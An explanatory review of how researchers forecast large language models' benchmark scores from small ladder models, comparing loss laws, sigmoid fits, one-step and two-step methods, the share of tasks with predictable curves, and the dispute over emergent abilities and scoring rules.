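# Which properties of a task make its capability curve predictable from small models

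## How a task score is forecast from small models

A large language model is a neural network that first learns, in a stage called pretraining, to predict each next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous collection of documents. Developers can normally afford only one pretraining run at full size, so they first train a set of much smaller models in the same way, test them, and extrapolate from their scores to the large model's. The smaller models are called ladder models because their sizes rise in steps. The extrapolated score is within a point or two of the large model's actual score on some tests and far off on others.

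The most common measure of a model's scale is its training compute, C, the number of arithmetic operations used to train it. For a model with N parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) trained on D tokens of text, C is about 6ND, because for each token, each parameter takes part in about two operations when the network makes a prediction and about four more when training adjusts the network.

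Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text outside its training data. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each actual next token, averaged over all tokens. A loss of 2.6 corresponds to a typical probability of about 7%, and a loss of 1.9 to about 15%.

Developers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with an answer key, to measure what a model can do. A capability curve plots a model's benchmark score against scale. On a multiple-choice test, the curve starts at the chance level, the score expected from guessing, which is 25% with four options. Task loss is an intermediate measure between pretraining loss and the benchmark score. It is the same kind of loss as pretraining loss, but measured only on the correct answers to the benchmark's questions. For example, one question in HellaSwag, a benchmark about everyday situations, describes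 a dog avoiding a bath and offers four continuations. To calculate the task loss, the tester gives the model the description followed by the correct continuation and measures the loss only on the continuation.

A forecast from ladder models holds the recipe fixed and varies only the scale, whereas a trend line through a company's successive releases reflects everything the company changed between models. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed that AI developers adopt perplexity, which carries the same information as the loss, as a common measure. OpenAI, where Pachocki is chief scientist, published its own figures alongside the proposal. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, plotted those figures by release date for the evaluation group METR. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156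 a year after that, seven times as fast. Extending the earlier line would have missed this acceleration.

### The loss law

Loss falls with scale so regularly that a short formula describes it:

L(N, D) = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens. The other five letters are constants that researchers fit to the ladder models. E is the loss a perfect predictor would still have, because the preceding words don't always determine the next one. A/N^α is the loss added by the network's limited size, and B/D^β is the loss added by the limited amount of training text. A and B scale these two terms, and the exponents α and β set how fast they shrink as N and D grow.

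Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, made this form popular. They fitted it to more than 400 models and got E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. With those constants the formula gives the following for a hypothetical small model and for two large ones, Gopher and Chinchilla:

| Model | N | D | A/N^α | B/D^β | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
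| Small model | 1 billion | 20 billion | 0.354 | 0.536 | 2.58 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |

Gopher and Chinchilla were trained with roughly equal compute, but Chinchilla performs better because Gopher was too big for the amount of text it trained on. Two models with the same compute C can therefore have different losses, so many forecasters put parameters N and tokens D into the formula separately. If every model in the ladder has the same ratio of tokens to parameters, the simpler L(C) = A/C^α + E is enough.

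The ladder can start with very small models, but only after a thorough search for good training settings, such as the learning rate. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) found the law in models of only 4 million parameters. With 4 or 16 combinations of settings per model size, they could not estimate the law at all. With 64 it was visible but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate. Even then, separate fits to models of 4 to 34 million parameters agreed near the data but diverged beyond it, because such small models give a very poor estimate of E, which makes up most of the predicted value at large scale.

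### From loss to score

Scores do not follow the loss law. A weak model guesses and sits at the chance level, a strong one closes in on 100%, and the climb happens in between. Forecasters therefore join loss to score with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve:

Acc(L) = c + (m − c) / (1 + e^(k(L − L₀)))

Here c is the floor, usually near the chance level, and m is the ceiling. L₀ is the loss at which the score is halfway between them, and k sets how steep the climb is. Take a made-up test with four options, for which the fit gives

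Acc = 0.25 + 0.75 / (1 + e^(6(L − 0.8)))

Two ladder models have task losses of 1.2 and 1.1, which the curve maps to scores of about 31% and 36%. The loss law forecasts a task loss of 0.7 for the large model, which the curve maps to a score of 73%. A straight line through the two ladder models would have predicted a score only a little above 50%.

An error of 0.05 in the forecast loss changes the predicted score by about 1.5 points near L = 1.2, where the curve is almost flat, and by about 5 points near L = 0.7, where it is steeper. Forecasting is difficult when the ladder models are on the flat part of the curve and the target model is on the steep part, as in the example.

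Real curves differ a great deal in steepness. Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, fitted sigmoids to eight benchmarks and got a steepness of k = 2.2 for CommonsenseQA and k = 12.7 for HellaSwag. At the steepest point of each curve, an error of 0.05 in the loss would shift the predicted score by about 2 points on CommonsenseQA and about 12 on HellaSwag. A score on a steep curve can still be forecast if the loss is predictable enough, as it was for HellaSwag, where the loss forecasts for two larger models missed by 0.3% and 1.2%.

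They also tried an alternative loss that takes the wrong options into account, but converting this loss to a score magnified errors too much. On PIQA, a two-option test of physical common sense, a loss of 0.69 corresponded to guessing and a loss of 0.65 to a score of 83%. For one large model, a 0.6% error in the loss became a 2.9% error in the score.

### One step or two

Forecasting a loss from scale and then a score from the loss is two-step prediction. One-step prediction skips the loss and fits the score directly to scale. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, did this at Apple with only two constants per benchmark:

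−log Q = A/C^α

Q is the score after a correction for guessing, (score − chance) / (1 − chance), so that 25% on a four-option test counts as 0 and a perfect score as 1. A and α are new constants, fitted to scores. The team fitted the formula to models with up to 6 × 10^21 operations of training compute and predicted the scores of models with up to 6.7 times more. The average error was 1.5 points, against 4.7 for a two-step forecast with a sigmoid on the same models. The team attributes the difference to compounding errors, because the sigmoid amplifies any error in the loss forecast.

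Bhagia and colleagues concluded the opposite. Their one-step formula did worse than the two-step method on four of eight benchmarks, and on CommonsenseQA the fitted curve did not depend on model size at all.

The two results conflict less than they seem to. Bhagia's team fitted seven constants to the final scores of only sixteen models, and the smaller of their two target models used about 80 times the compute of the largest ladder model. Apple's team fitted two constants to far more models and extrapolated much less far. A one-step formula with few constants therefore looks like the better choice for short extrapolations, but the Apple experiments do not test long ones.

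Forecasting loss first and then score lets researchers use more data to fit the sigmoid. A single training run yields many saved versions of a model, each with its own loss and score, and all of them can be used. Bhagia's team had about 1,400 such points. Older and larger models can help too. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta forecast its flagship model's score on ARC Challenge, a set of grade-school science questions. The small models were trained with up to 10^22 operations and the flagship with 3.8 × 10^25, nearly 4,000 times more, yet the forecast was only slightly low. But Meta also used its earlier Llama 2 models to fit the sigmoid, and some of them were trained with more compute than the small models. Only the loss half of the forecast came purely from small models, and the paper shows the forecast for only one benchmark.

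Forecasters also disagree about which loss to use as the intermediate step. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) used pretraining loss in *Scaling Laws for Predicting Downstream Performance in LLMs*. From models of up to 3 billion parameters, they predicted the scores of models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters to within 5% and 10%. However, pretraining loss can stand in for ability only when the training data is the same, which is the condition Lourie and colleagues give for two models with equal loss to have equal capabilities. If the data changes, the curve from loss to score may no longer hold.

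A measure tailored to the task can forecast its score better than ordinary loss. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) tests such measures by projecting the performance of a single 7-billion-parameter model about 18 times further along its own training run. On HellaSwag, the typical error was 0.3 points with the tailored measure and 9 points with ordinary loss.

### Score, ranking and threshold

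So far, "predictable" has meant that the larger model's score can be forecast. Developers often need less than that. If they are choosing between two sets of training data, they only need to know which will produce the better large model, so a forecast that is ten points too low for both is good enough.

Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, measured how often small models get this ranking right. They trained models on 25 collections of text, at sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, and counted the pairs in which the same collection came out ahead at the small size and at 1 billion parameters. Comparing models of a single small size, such as 150 million parameters, identified the better collection in about 80% of pairs, compared with 50% for random guessing. None of the eight extrapolation methods they tried was more accurate for the same compute.

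A benchmark's model rankings can be easy to predict even when its scores are hard to predict, and vice versa. ARC Easy, a simpler set of science questions, gave reliable rankings from very little compute, while HellaSwag needed far more. But the two-step forecasts by Bhagia and colleagues of a 7-billion-parameter model's scores missed by 9.4% on ARC Easy and only 1.4% on HellaSwag. A claim that a benchmark is "predictable" is therefore unclear unless it specifies rankings or scores.

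People who worry about dangerous abilities tend to ask instead about a threshold, the scale at which a model begins to succeed at a task. This threshold is hardest to predict when the capability curve is a breakthrough, flat at first and then rising steeply, because the small models all score at chance or zero, which leaves no trend to extrapolate. The shape of the curve is partly an effect of how testers score the task.

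Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, got a signal from small models that score at chance by finetuning them on examples of the task. The finetuned models rose above chance earlier, at a higher pretraining loss, and more examples made this happen earlier still. The researchers fitted a curve to that shift and extrapolated it to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt. On four benchmarks, they predicted the point where models rise above chance to within 0.1 in pretraining loss. In the best cases, the forecast worked from models with a quarter of the compute needed to reach that point, which gives only fairly short notice. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) takes a related approach to forecasting the score itself. Small models that get nothing right unaided do score when the prompt includes hints, and their accuracy rises smoothly with the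 amount of help, which gives forecasters a trend to work from.

### The GPT-4 forecast

The best-known early forecast of a capability comes from OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI first predicted GPT-4's final loss on the company's internal code very closely, using a loss law fitted to models with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It then tried to predict performance on HumanEval, a set of short Python programming problems that measures ability more directly than loss does.

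OpenAI forecast GPT-4's pass rate in one step. For each problem, the pass rate is the share of a model's attempts that solve it. OpenAI found that minus the logarithm of the pass rate, averaged over a group of problems, falls with compute C as a power law, α × C^(−k), where α and k are constants. It fitted these constants using models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute and registered its predictions before GPT-4's training finished, so nobody could adjust the formula afterwards to suit the result.

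The formula only works if every model's pass rate is above zero, and small models almost never solve the hardest problems. OpenAI therefore excluded the 15 hardest and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty, based on how well smaller models had done. The report plots the third-easiest group, where the prediction was very accurate. Predictions were almost as accurate for the other groups except the easiest, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted.

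## How many tasks follow a predictable curve

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) sorted 46 tasks by the shape of their curves and found that only 18, or 39%, improved smoothly with scale. They reused scores that Gadre and colleagues (2025) had published for models trained on several collections of web text, and plotted each score against loss on held-out text instead of against compute. Their count therefore covers only the step from loss to score, and doesn't account for any added difficulty in forecasting the loss itself.

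The other 28 tasks fell into five groups:

- **Inverse:** the score falls as the loss improves.
- **Nonmonotonic:** the score switches between rising and falling. CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, did this.
- **Noisy:** the score rises, but individual models land far above or below the trend. OpenBookQA, a science test with only 500 questions, gave Bhagia and colleagues similar trouble, because its score jumped about between saved versions of the same model.
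- **Trendless:** the score is flat, or so scattered that no direction is visible. BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages, looked like this in a second collection of models.
- **Breakthrough:** the score is flat, climbs abruptly and then levels off. Bhagia's team saw an abrupt climb of this kind on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, when the prompt listed the options by letter. Their large models guessed early in training and then improved very quickly.

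The 39% depends partly on judgment, because Lourie, Hu and Cho sorted the curves by eye using informal definitions. They argue that researchers would disagree about formal criteria too, and another team might well sort a few tasks differently. Lourie, Hu and Cho also counted breakthrough curves as irregular, although such a curve is roughly the S-shape that two-step forecasters deliberately fit. Calling it irregular seems right if all the ladder models are on the flat part of the curve, but too strict if some have started to improve. They looked at complete curves and didn't test any forecasts, so a curve could count as smooth even if a fit to its lower half would have missed the upper half.

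The 46 tasks are also not a random sample of everything a language model might do. They include HellaSwag, BoolQ and tasks from BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks that hundreds of researchers contributed. A different selection could give a much higher or lower share of tasks with predictable curves. Still, the count shows that irregular curves are easy to find among widely used tests.

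### Averages and single tasks

Gadre and colleagues had drawn nearly the opposite conclusion from the same models in *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks*. They forecast the average error over 17 tasks, which is easier to predict than the error on a single task. If each task strayed from its trend by about 5 points, independently of the others, the average would stray by only about 5/√17, or 1.2 points. Real tasks share some of their deviations, so the deviations cancel less than this, but averaging still hides a lot of irregularity in individual tasks.

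In *How Predictable Is Language Model Benchmark Performance?*, Owen (2024) extrapolated BIG-bench performance across a tenfold increase in compute. The average error was about 6 percentage points for the combined score on BIG-bench Hard, a selection of the harder tasks, and about 18 points for individual tasks. Forecasts for individual tasks still beat chance by a clear margin. His models came from eleven architectures, so the training recipe varied along with the scale. Errors might have been smaller with models of different sizes trained on the same recipe.

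Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, found a similar contrast among more than 4,000 models on a public leaderboard. They estimated how steeply raw benchmark scores rise with model size, and how much that slope varies with the benchmark, architecture, contributor and tuning method. On a scale where 1 means the same slope everywhere, raw scores got 0.53, so the variation between settings was nearly as large as the overall trend. The slope for a general factor, a statistical estimate of the ability that all the benchmarks share, was much more stable, at 0.97. Many of the models are modified copies of a few originals, so this compares finished models rather than forecasting from a ladder. But like Owen's result, it suggests that a developer can predict overall performance correctly and still be badly wrong about a particular task that matters.

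*Beyond the Imitation Game* (Srivastava, Rastogi and colleagues, 2022), which introduced BIG-bench, reported that tasks with a large component of knowledge or memorisation commonly improve gradually and predictably. Tasks that jump at some critical scale often involve several steps or components, or a brittle scoring rule, such as one that gives no credit for a nearly correct answer. The paper based this rule on existing curves, so the rule began as a description and had not been tested as a forecast.

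### Forecasts for individual benchmarks

Bhagia and colleagues tested forecasts one benchmark at a time. They trained a ladder of sixteen small models, one for each combination of four sizes, from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, and four training lengths, 20, 40, 100 and 200 tokens per parameter. They used the ladder to predict the performance of two target models, which had 7 billion and 13 billion parameters and were trained on about 4 trillion and 5 trillion tokens. Training the ladder took 5.2 × 10^21 operations, just under 1% of the compute used for the two targets together.

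For MMLU, PIQA and Social IQa, a test about social situations, the forecasts were within 2 points of both targets' actual scores. The HellaSwag forecast for the larger target was off by slightly more than 2 points. The forecasts for ARC Easy and ARC Challenge were 8 to 11 points too low. Much of this error came from the first step, where the loss law overestimated the task loss on ARC Easy by 13% for the smaller target and 16% for the larger one. The loss forecasts for CommonsenseQA were about as bad, but the score forecasts were off by only 3.1 and 3.5 points because scores on that test change little with loss.

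When the ladder used 0.1% of the smaller target model's compute instead of 3.2%, the relative error on MMLU rose from 1.3% to about 12%. Using larger ladder models helped more than training small ones for longer. The same ladder had larger errors when predicting a 32-billion-parameter model, though its predictions were still more accurate for tasks with steadier scores.

Krajewski and colleagues were more optimistic. They trained models of up to 17 billion parameters, in about 130 experiments, and forecast scores on twelve benchmarks directly from compute. The average error was 2.0 points. Eleven of the forecasts were within 3 points, and the other, for a set of grade-school maths problems called GSM8K, was off by 5.6 points. On LBPP, a set of Python problems, the score was low enough that an error of 1.5 points amounted to 13% of it.

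The table gives the forecast errors, in points, for the eight benchmarks in the ladder study. Bhagia's team made each forecast twice, once using task loss and once using loss on C4, a general collection of web text. Each pair of numbers gives the errors for the 7-billion-parameter and 13-billion-parameter target models.

| Benchmark | Ladder, via task loss | Ladder, via C4 loss | Krajewski and colleagues, direct from compute |
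|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.6 / 0.3 | 1.1 / 2.6 | not tested |
| PIQA | 0.8 / 0.9 | 0.6 / 1.2 | 1.5 |
| Social IQa | 1.2 / 1.7 | 3.7 / 4.7 | not tested |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 / 2.1 | 3.7 / 4.7 | 3.0 |
| CommonsenseQA | 3.1 / 3.5 | 4.2 / 5.2 | not tested |
| OpenBookQA | 5.2 / 3.7 | 1.0 / 5.1 | not tested |
| ARC Easy | 8.0 / 10.0 | 1.0 / 1.7 | 1.9 |
| ARC Challenge | 10.4 / 11.1 | 0.9 / 2.5 | 0.7 |

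The two teams found different tasks hard to forecast. ARC Challenge had the worst forecast of the eight tasks in Bhagia's ladder study when the team used task loss as an intermediate step, but the second best of the twelve in Krajewski's study. HellaSwag had one of the better forecasts in the ladder study and the second worst in Krajewski's.

Changing the method within the ladder study produces the same reversal. Predicting through C4 loss instead of task loss cut the ARC errors to 2.5 points or less but at least doubled the errors on HellaSwag and Social IQa. So the larger ARC errors came from the task loss, not from anything inherently unpredictable about ARC scores. Forecasters can't easily exploit this, though, because nobody knows which loss will work best until the large model exists. Bhagia's team suspects that C4 loss did well partly because C4's text resembles some of the tests,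 and it recommends task loss as the general rule.

### Better curve-fitting and its limits

Some curves may look irregular only because the formula is too rigid. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) replaces the formula with a small neural network, trained on 144 earlier training runs to predict how scores develop. For a new run, the network uses the scores from the first 20% of training and the probabilities that the model being trained gives to individual tokens of held-out text to forecast the scores for the remaining 80%.

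Over 66 tasks, the network's mean error was 1.99 points, compared with 3.56 for a sigmoid. The sigmoid had an advantage in this comparison because it used the true later losses, which a real forecaster would have to predict. About 90% of the improvement came from learning directly from past scores instead of fitting a fixed formula to the loss, and the rest came from using token probabilities.

Among the well-known tests, the error fell most on HellaSwag, from 4.0 points with the sigmoid to 0.5 with the network. HellaSwag's curve seems to be regular, but the sigmoid described it badly. On BoolQ the error only fell from 6.5 points to 5.3, and none of the four other methods in the comparison got below 5. Since six quite different methods all did badly on BoolQ, the choice of formula is probably not the main problem there.

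Hu's team also included a baseline that always predicts the average score from the training runs. This comparison is useful because even a poor method can have a small error on a task where scores barely change. On Social IQa, the baseline missed by only 2.4 points. On MMLU, it missed by 3.9 points and the sigmoid by 3.6, so although the sigmoid's error looks small, it captured very little of how MMLU scores change.

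Unlike a ladder, the network extrapolates from a training run already under way, so the developer must complete a fifth of the run before getting a forecast. This makes it more useful for deciding whether to continue a run than whether to start one.

### Why the studies disagree

Much of the distance between "39%" and "reliable" comes from how the researchers set up their tests.

They chose different tasks, to begin with. Lourie, Hu and Cho worked through a large existing collection. Bhagia's team picked eight benchmarks and left out BoolQ and WinoGrande, a test of what ambiguous pronouns refer to, because their losses and scores were noisier. (When the team did run the 7-billion forecast for BoolQ, the score was off by only 1.8%, although the loss was off by 11.4%. The errors in the two steps seem to have partly cancelled, which is luck and not predictability.)

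They also treated weak models differently. Krajewski's team fitted its formula only to models that scored at least 5 points above chance. This is sensible because scores near chance are mostly noise, but it removes the flat stretch of the curve where forecasting is hardest. The team reports that extrapolation is reliable only above a minimum amount of compute, which varies by task. A developer trying to forecast when an ability will first appear has, by definition, only models below that minimum.

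The studies also extrapolated over very different distances. Krajewski's team stayed fairly close to the models in its fit, while Bhagia's larger target model used about 200 times the compute of the largest ladder model. Hu's network extrapolates a run to five times its observed length, and Lourie, Hu and Cho did not extrapolate at all.

The results are compatible once these differences are accounted for. Most scores on well-known benchmarks can be predicted to within about 3 points when the models score clearly above chance and the extrapolation is short. None of the four studies justifies the same confidence when those conditions don't hold.

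### The same task in different setups

Whether a task is predictable can depend on which models are tested. Lourie, Hu and Cho compared Gadre's models with those that Magnusson and colleagues had trained for their study of training data, using the ten tasks that appeared in both collections. They measured every model's loss on the same text to make the curves comparable, but three of the ten tasks still showed clearly different trends in the two collections.

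CommonsenseQA changed the most between the two collections. Its curve rose and fell in Gadre's models but was smooth in Magnusson's. The two teams used different architectures, prompts and question formats, and Gadre's version of the test offered fewer answer options, which raises the score a model gets by guessing. It is unclear from the comparison which of these differences mattered. MMLU scores rose in both collections, but the curves had different shapes and very different amounts of noise.

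BoolQ had a visible trend in Gadre's models but not in Magnusson's, and here the cause is clearer. Magnusson's models covered too narrow a range of losses. Suppose, for illustration, that a score rises by 2 points over the range the models cover, while individual models scatter by 3 points around the trend. The trend would be almost invisible. Over three times that range, the score would rise by 6 points with the same scatter, and the trend would be easy to see. So a task can appear trendless because scale doesn't help or only because the models cover too narrow a range of losses.

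The text used to measure the loss also affects the curve. Lourie, Hu and Cho compared models trained on C4 with models trained on RedPajama, another large text collection, and plotted the same scores against loss on different texts. On HellaSwag, both groups followed the same curve when the researchers measured loss on C4. When they measured it on computer code instead, the curves separated, and the C4 models appeared to score much better at a given loss. On CoQA, a test of conversational questions about a passage, the RedPajama models looked better with one choice of text and the C4 models with the other.

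Changing the training data can also remove a task from the predictable group. Krajewski's main models trained on a mixture of web text, code and mathematics. When the team trained similar models on C4 alone, scores on the code and maths tests stayed at chance level, so there was no curve to fit. Eight of the twelve benchmarks still rose more than 10 points above chance, and the same formula fitted those well.

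Formulas fitted in one setup are also much less accurate in another. Hu's team fitted sigmoids to one family of models and applied them to two others, which differed in training data, size and architecture. The errors were about four times as large as on new runs from the original family. For a developer, the safest evidence that a task is predictable is therefore a successful forecast with the developer's own recipe, prompts and scoring, which is much stronger evidence than somebody else's smooth curve for the same benchmark.

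### Badly tuned small models

A predictable task can also look unpredictable if the forecaster trains the small models badly. In their 2026 work on small-scale experiments, Lourie and colleagues found that a thorough search over training settings is needed because the smallest models are unusually sensitive to them.

The team tried random combinations of settings and counted how many brought a model within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss it could reach. The share was 7.9% for models with 4 million parameters and 28.1% for models with 134 million. A developer who tries four random combinations therefore has about a 28% chance of finding a good one at the smaller size and about a 73% chance at the larger. With so few tries, most of the smallest models fall short of their best loss by varying amounts, and this scatter obscures the law.

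Other choices mattered less. Researchers have long argued about which parameters to count in the loss law, but the answer made little difference. Lowering the learning rate towards the end of training cut the squared error of the forecasts by 98%. The law was still recognisable without this step, and it disappeared only when tuning was poor.

A thorough search for good training settings is practical at this scale. Training one model with a billion parameters takes as much compute as 64 runs with 134 million or 65,536 runs with 4 million, if the amount of text grows in proportion to model size. Few teams search this widely. Bhagia's team used a published rule to calculate the settings for its ladder from those of the 7-billion-parameter target. That may have reduced accuracy somewhat, but its smallest model had 190 million parameters, and good settings are easier to find at that size than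 for smaller models.

Better tuning probably wouldn't make most of the 28 irregular tasks predictable. Lourie, Hu and Cho plotted scores against loss, and models with the same training data and the same loss tend to have the same abilities. A badly tuned model has a higher loss and a correspondingly worse score, so it stays on the same curve. If a task's score falls as the loss improves, it will keep falling however well the small models are trained. Tuning should still help developers who forecast from compute, because it makes loss easier to predict from compute.

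## Scoring rules and question formats

A test score can stay flat while a model steadily improves. Suppose a test asks for sums with five-digit answers and gives a point only if all five digits are right. If a model gets each digit right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p^5. The table shows how the score changes as p rises in equal steps.

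| Chance of getting each digit right | Average number of wrong digits | Chance of getting the whole answer right |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3.5 | 0.2% |
| 50% | 2.5 | 3.1% |
| 70% | 1.5 | 16.8% |
| 90% | 0.5 | 59.0% |

The number of wrong digits falls by one at each step, which is easy to extrapolate, but the score barely changes at first and then rises sharply. A forecaster who saw only the scores in the first two rows might conclude that models of this kind can't add.

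Exact match scoring gives a model no credit for an answer that is nearly correct. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test is similarly strict, because a model gets one point if it assigns the highest probability to the right option and nothing if that option is a close second.

### The dispute over breakthroughs

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, collected dozens of examples from earlier work of abilities that smaller models lack and larger ones have. They called these abilities emergent and argued that nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from the smaller models. On arithmetic problems, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 operations, and Google's LaMDA models until about 10^23. On MMLU, three families of models did no better than guessing at around 10^22 operations and much better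 at 3 to 5 × 10^23.

Results on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, show that a flat curve can be misleading. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance when the prompt contained one worked example, and its developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be the cause. Google's PaLM, which had the same general design, later scored well above chance with about eight times the compute.

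Wei's team recognised that scoring might be part of the explanation. On six BIG-bench tasks, the loss on the correct answers fell with scale even among small models whose scores stayed near chance. But the team thought this explanation was incomplete, because breakthroughs also appeared on classification tasks, where there is no long answer to get exactly right. The falling loss also didn't predict the scale at which the score would rise sharply.

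Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, took the scoring explanation further by scoring the same GPT-3 answers to two arithmetic tasks in two ways. With exact match, accuracy jumped abruptly with scale when the correct answers were longer. When they instead counted how many symbols they had to add, delete or change to correct each answer, performance improved smoothly with scale. By generating more test questions, they also found that even the smallest model, with 350 million parameters, sometimes got the whole answer right.

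They then looked at published BIG-bench results. More than 92% of the breakthroughs that an earlier researcher had identified by hand appeared under either exact match or multiple-choice accuracy. That figure is weak evidence by itself, since popular scoring rules will account for many breakthroughs whatever the cause. Rescoring the same outputs is a better test. LaMDA's breakthroughs on several multiple-choice tasks disappeared when the researchers rescored its outputs with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the probability the model gave each option and the ideal value (1 for the right option, 0 for the rest).

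Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo created breakthroughs in image models, where nobody had reported any. A network that gets steadily better at recognising handwritten digits appears to improve suddenly if it scores a point only when it gets every image in a set right. A scoring rule can therefore produce a breakthrough without any sudden change in the model, and this explanation is convincing for GPT-3's arithmetic. The researchers don't extend it to every case, and they state that language models may still have emergent abilities.

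Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, found that some capability curves had flat stretches that remained after a change of metric. They trained models with 1.5 billion, 6 billion and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and tested saved versions of each on twelve benchmarks. Scores on eight benchmarks rose from the start. On the other four, all three models stayed at the level of guessing until their pretraining loss fell to about 2.2. These four were MMLU, GSM8K, a Chinese translation of GSM8K, and C-Eval, a collection of Chinese exam questions similar to MMLU. The team then rescored MMLU and C-Eval using the probability of the correct option, and again using the Brier score. On both metrics, the models still did no better than guessing until they reached the same loss threshold.

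The Brier score can improve without any learning. On a four-option test where each letter is right equally often, a model that always gives A a probability of 100% gets an average Brier score of 1.5, and a model that always gives each letter 25% gets 0.75. Lower is better, so the second model looks twice as good, although neither uses the question. Only a score below 0.75 is better than guessing. Du's team applied this reasoning to the LaMDA results and concluded that only the largest LaMDA model beat guessing. If they are right, the smooth curves in those results don't show small models making progress on the tasks. Their argument depends on an assumption about how Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo normalised their scores.

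Du and colleagues give good evidence that scores start flat on the two exam collections, but weaker evidence for the maths problems, which they didn't rescore with a continuous metric. Scores climbed gradually once the loss had passed the threshold, so this isn't evidence of a sudden jump. The flat start is the bigger problem for a forecaster because it leaves nothing to extrapolate. Another developer can't simply reuse the threshold of 2.2, because the loss depends on the training text and on how the model divides text into tokens.

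*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey that covers the dispute, also concludes that continuous metrics smooth out only some of the jumps.

### From log-probability to accuracy

If all-or-nothing scoring were the only problem with multiple-choice tests, a continuous metric would make them predictable. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, showed that much of the predictability disappears earlier in the calculation. They used five families of models and twelve benchmarks, and followed each question through the steps that turn a model's output into a score:

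1. The model gives the text of the right option a log-probability, which is its loss on that text with the sign reversed.
2. Exponentiating the log-probability gives an ordinary probability, p(right).
3. Dividing by the total for all the listed options gives the right option's share: p(right) / [p(right) + p(wrong 1) + p(wrong 2) + …].
4. The model scores 1 if the right option has the largest share and 0 otherwise.

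For each question, the researchers calculated how closely the result of each step correlated with training compute across the models in a family. A correlation of 1 means that the value always rises with compute. They used the ARC Challenge science questions as their main example:

| Measure | Share of questions with a correlation above 0.75 |
|---|---|
| Log-probability of the right option | about 90% |
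| Probability of the right option | about 90% |
| Right option's share among the listed options | about 40% |
| Brier score | about 40% |
| Accuracy | lower still |

The second row matches the first because these are rank correlations, which depend only on the order of the models, and exponentiating doesn't change the order. The big drop comes when the wrong options enter the calculation. An invented example shows how they can upset a forecast:

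| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the right option | 1% | 3% |
| Probabilities of the wrong options | 0.4%, 0.3%, 0.3% | 4%, 0.5%, 0.5% |
| Right option's share | 50% | 37.5% |
| Score | 1 | 0 |

The larger model gives the right option a probability of 3%, three times what the smaller model gave it, but it gives one wrong option ten times as much as the smaller model did and gets the question wrong. A forecaster who had predicted the 3% perfectly would still have mispredicted the score. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the probabilities of right and wrong options tend to rise together with scale, but for a given probability of the right option, the probability of the wrong ones can vary by several orders of magnitude.

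The Brier score does little to make performance easier to predict, because it is computed after the wrong options enter the calculation. This limits the earlier paper's advice to prefer continuous metrics, since a continuous metric can still be hard to predict.

The order of the rows was similar across most benchmarks, model families and ways of measuring correlation. But part of the final drop occurs because a score that can only be 0 or 1 can't follow compute closely. Even if every model above some level of compute gets a question right and every model below it gets it wrong, the rank correlation is at most about 0.87. If only the top fifth of models get it right, the limit is about 0.69. This limit doesn't affect the much larger drop from 90% to 40%, because the option's share can take any value between 0 and 1.

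These figures also describe single questions, and a forecast for a whole test can be much more accurate. Bhagia's team predicted MMLU accuracy to within a point. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that shifts among the wrong options don't simply cancel out when averaged. But the number of questions on which a wrong option scores highest may still change regularly with scale, even if nobody can predict which ones.

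Forecasting each wrong option's probability separately, question by question, might improve predictions. Schaeffer's team suggests this but leaves open whether such trends would extrapolate. A reason for caution is that Bhagia's team tried an alternative loss that took wrong options into account, and converting it to a score magnified the errors.

### Success rates too small to measure

Small models can also appear to have no ability because the test has too few questions. Suppose a model solves a type of problem once in 10,000 attempts. If it makes one attempt at each of 500 questions, the expected number of successes is 0.05, and the score is exactly zero about 95% of the time. A model that succeeds ten times as often, once in 1,000 attempts, still scores zero about 61% of the time. The tenfold improvement may well be part of a regular trend, but a test this small usually doesn't detect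 it.

Making more attempts solves this problem. With 100,000 attempts, or 200 per question, the first model succeeds about 10 times and the second about 100 times. The first model's estimate is still rough, since the count will often be off by about three, but it is accurate enough to place a point on a curve that spans several orders of magnitude.

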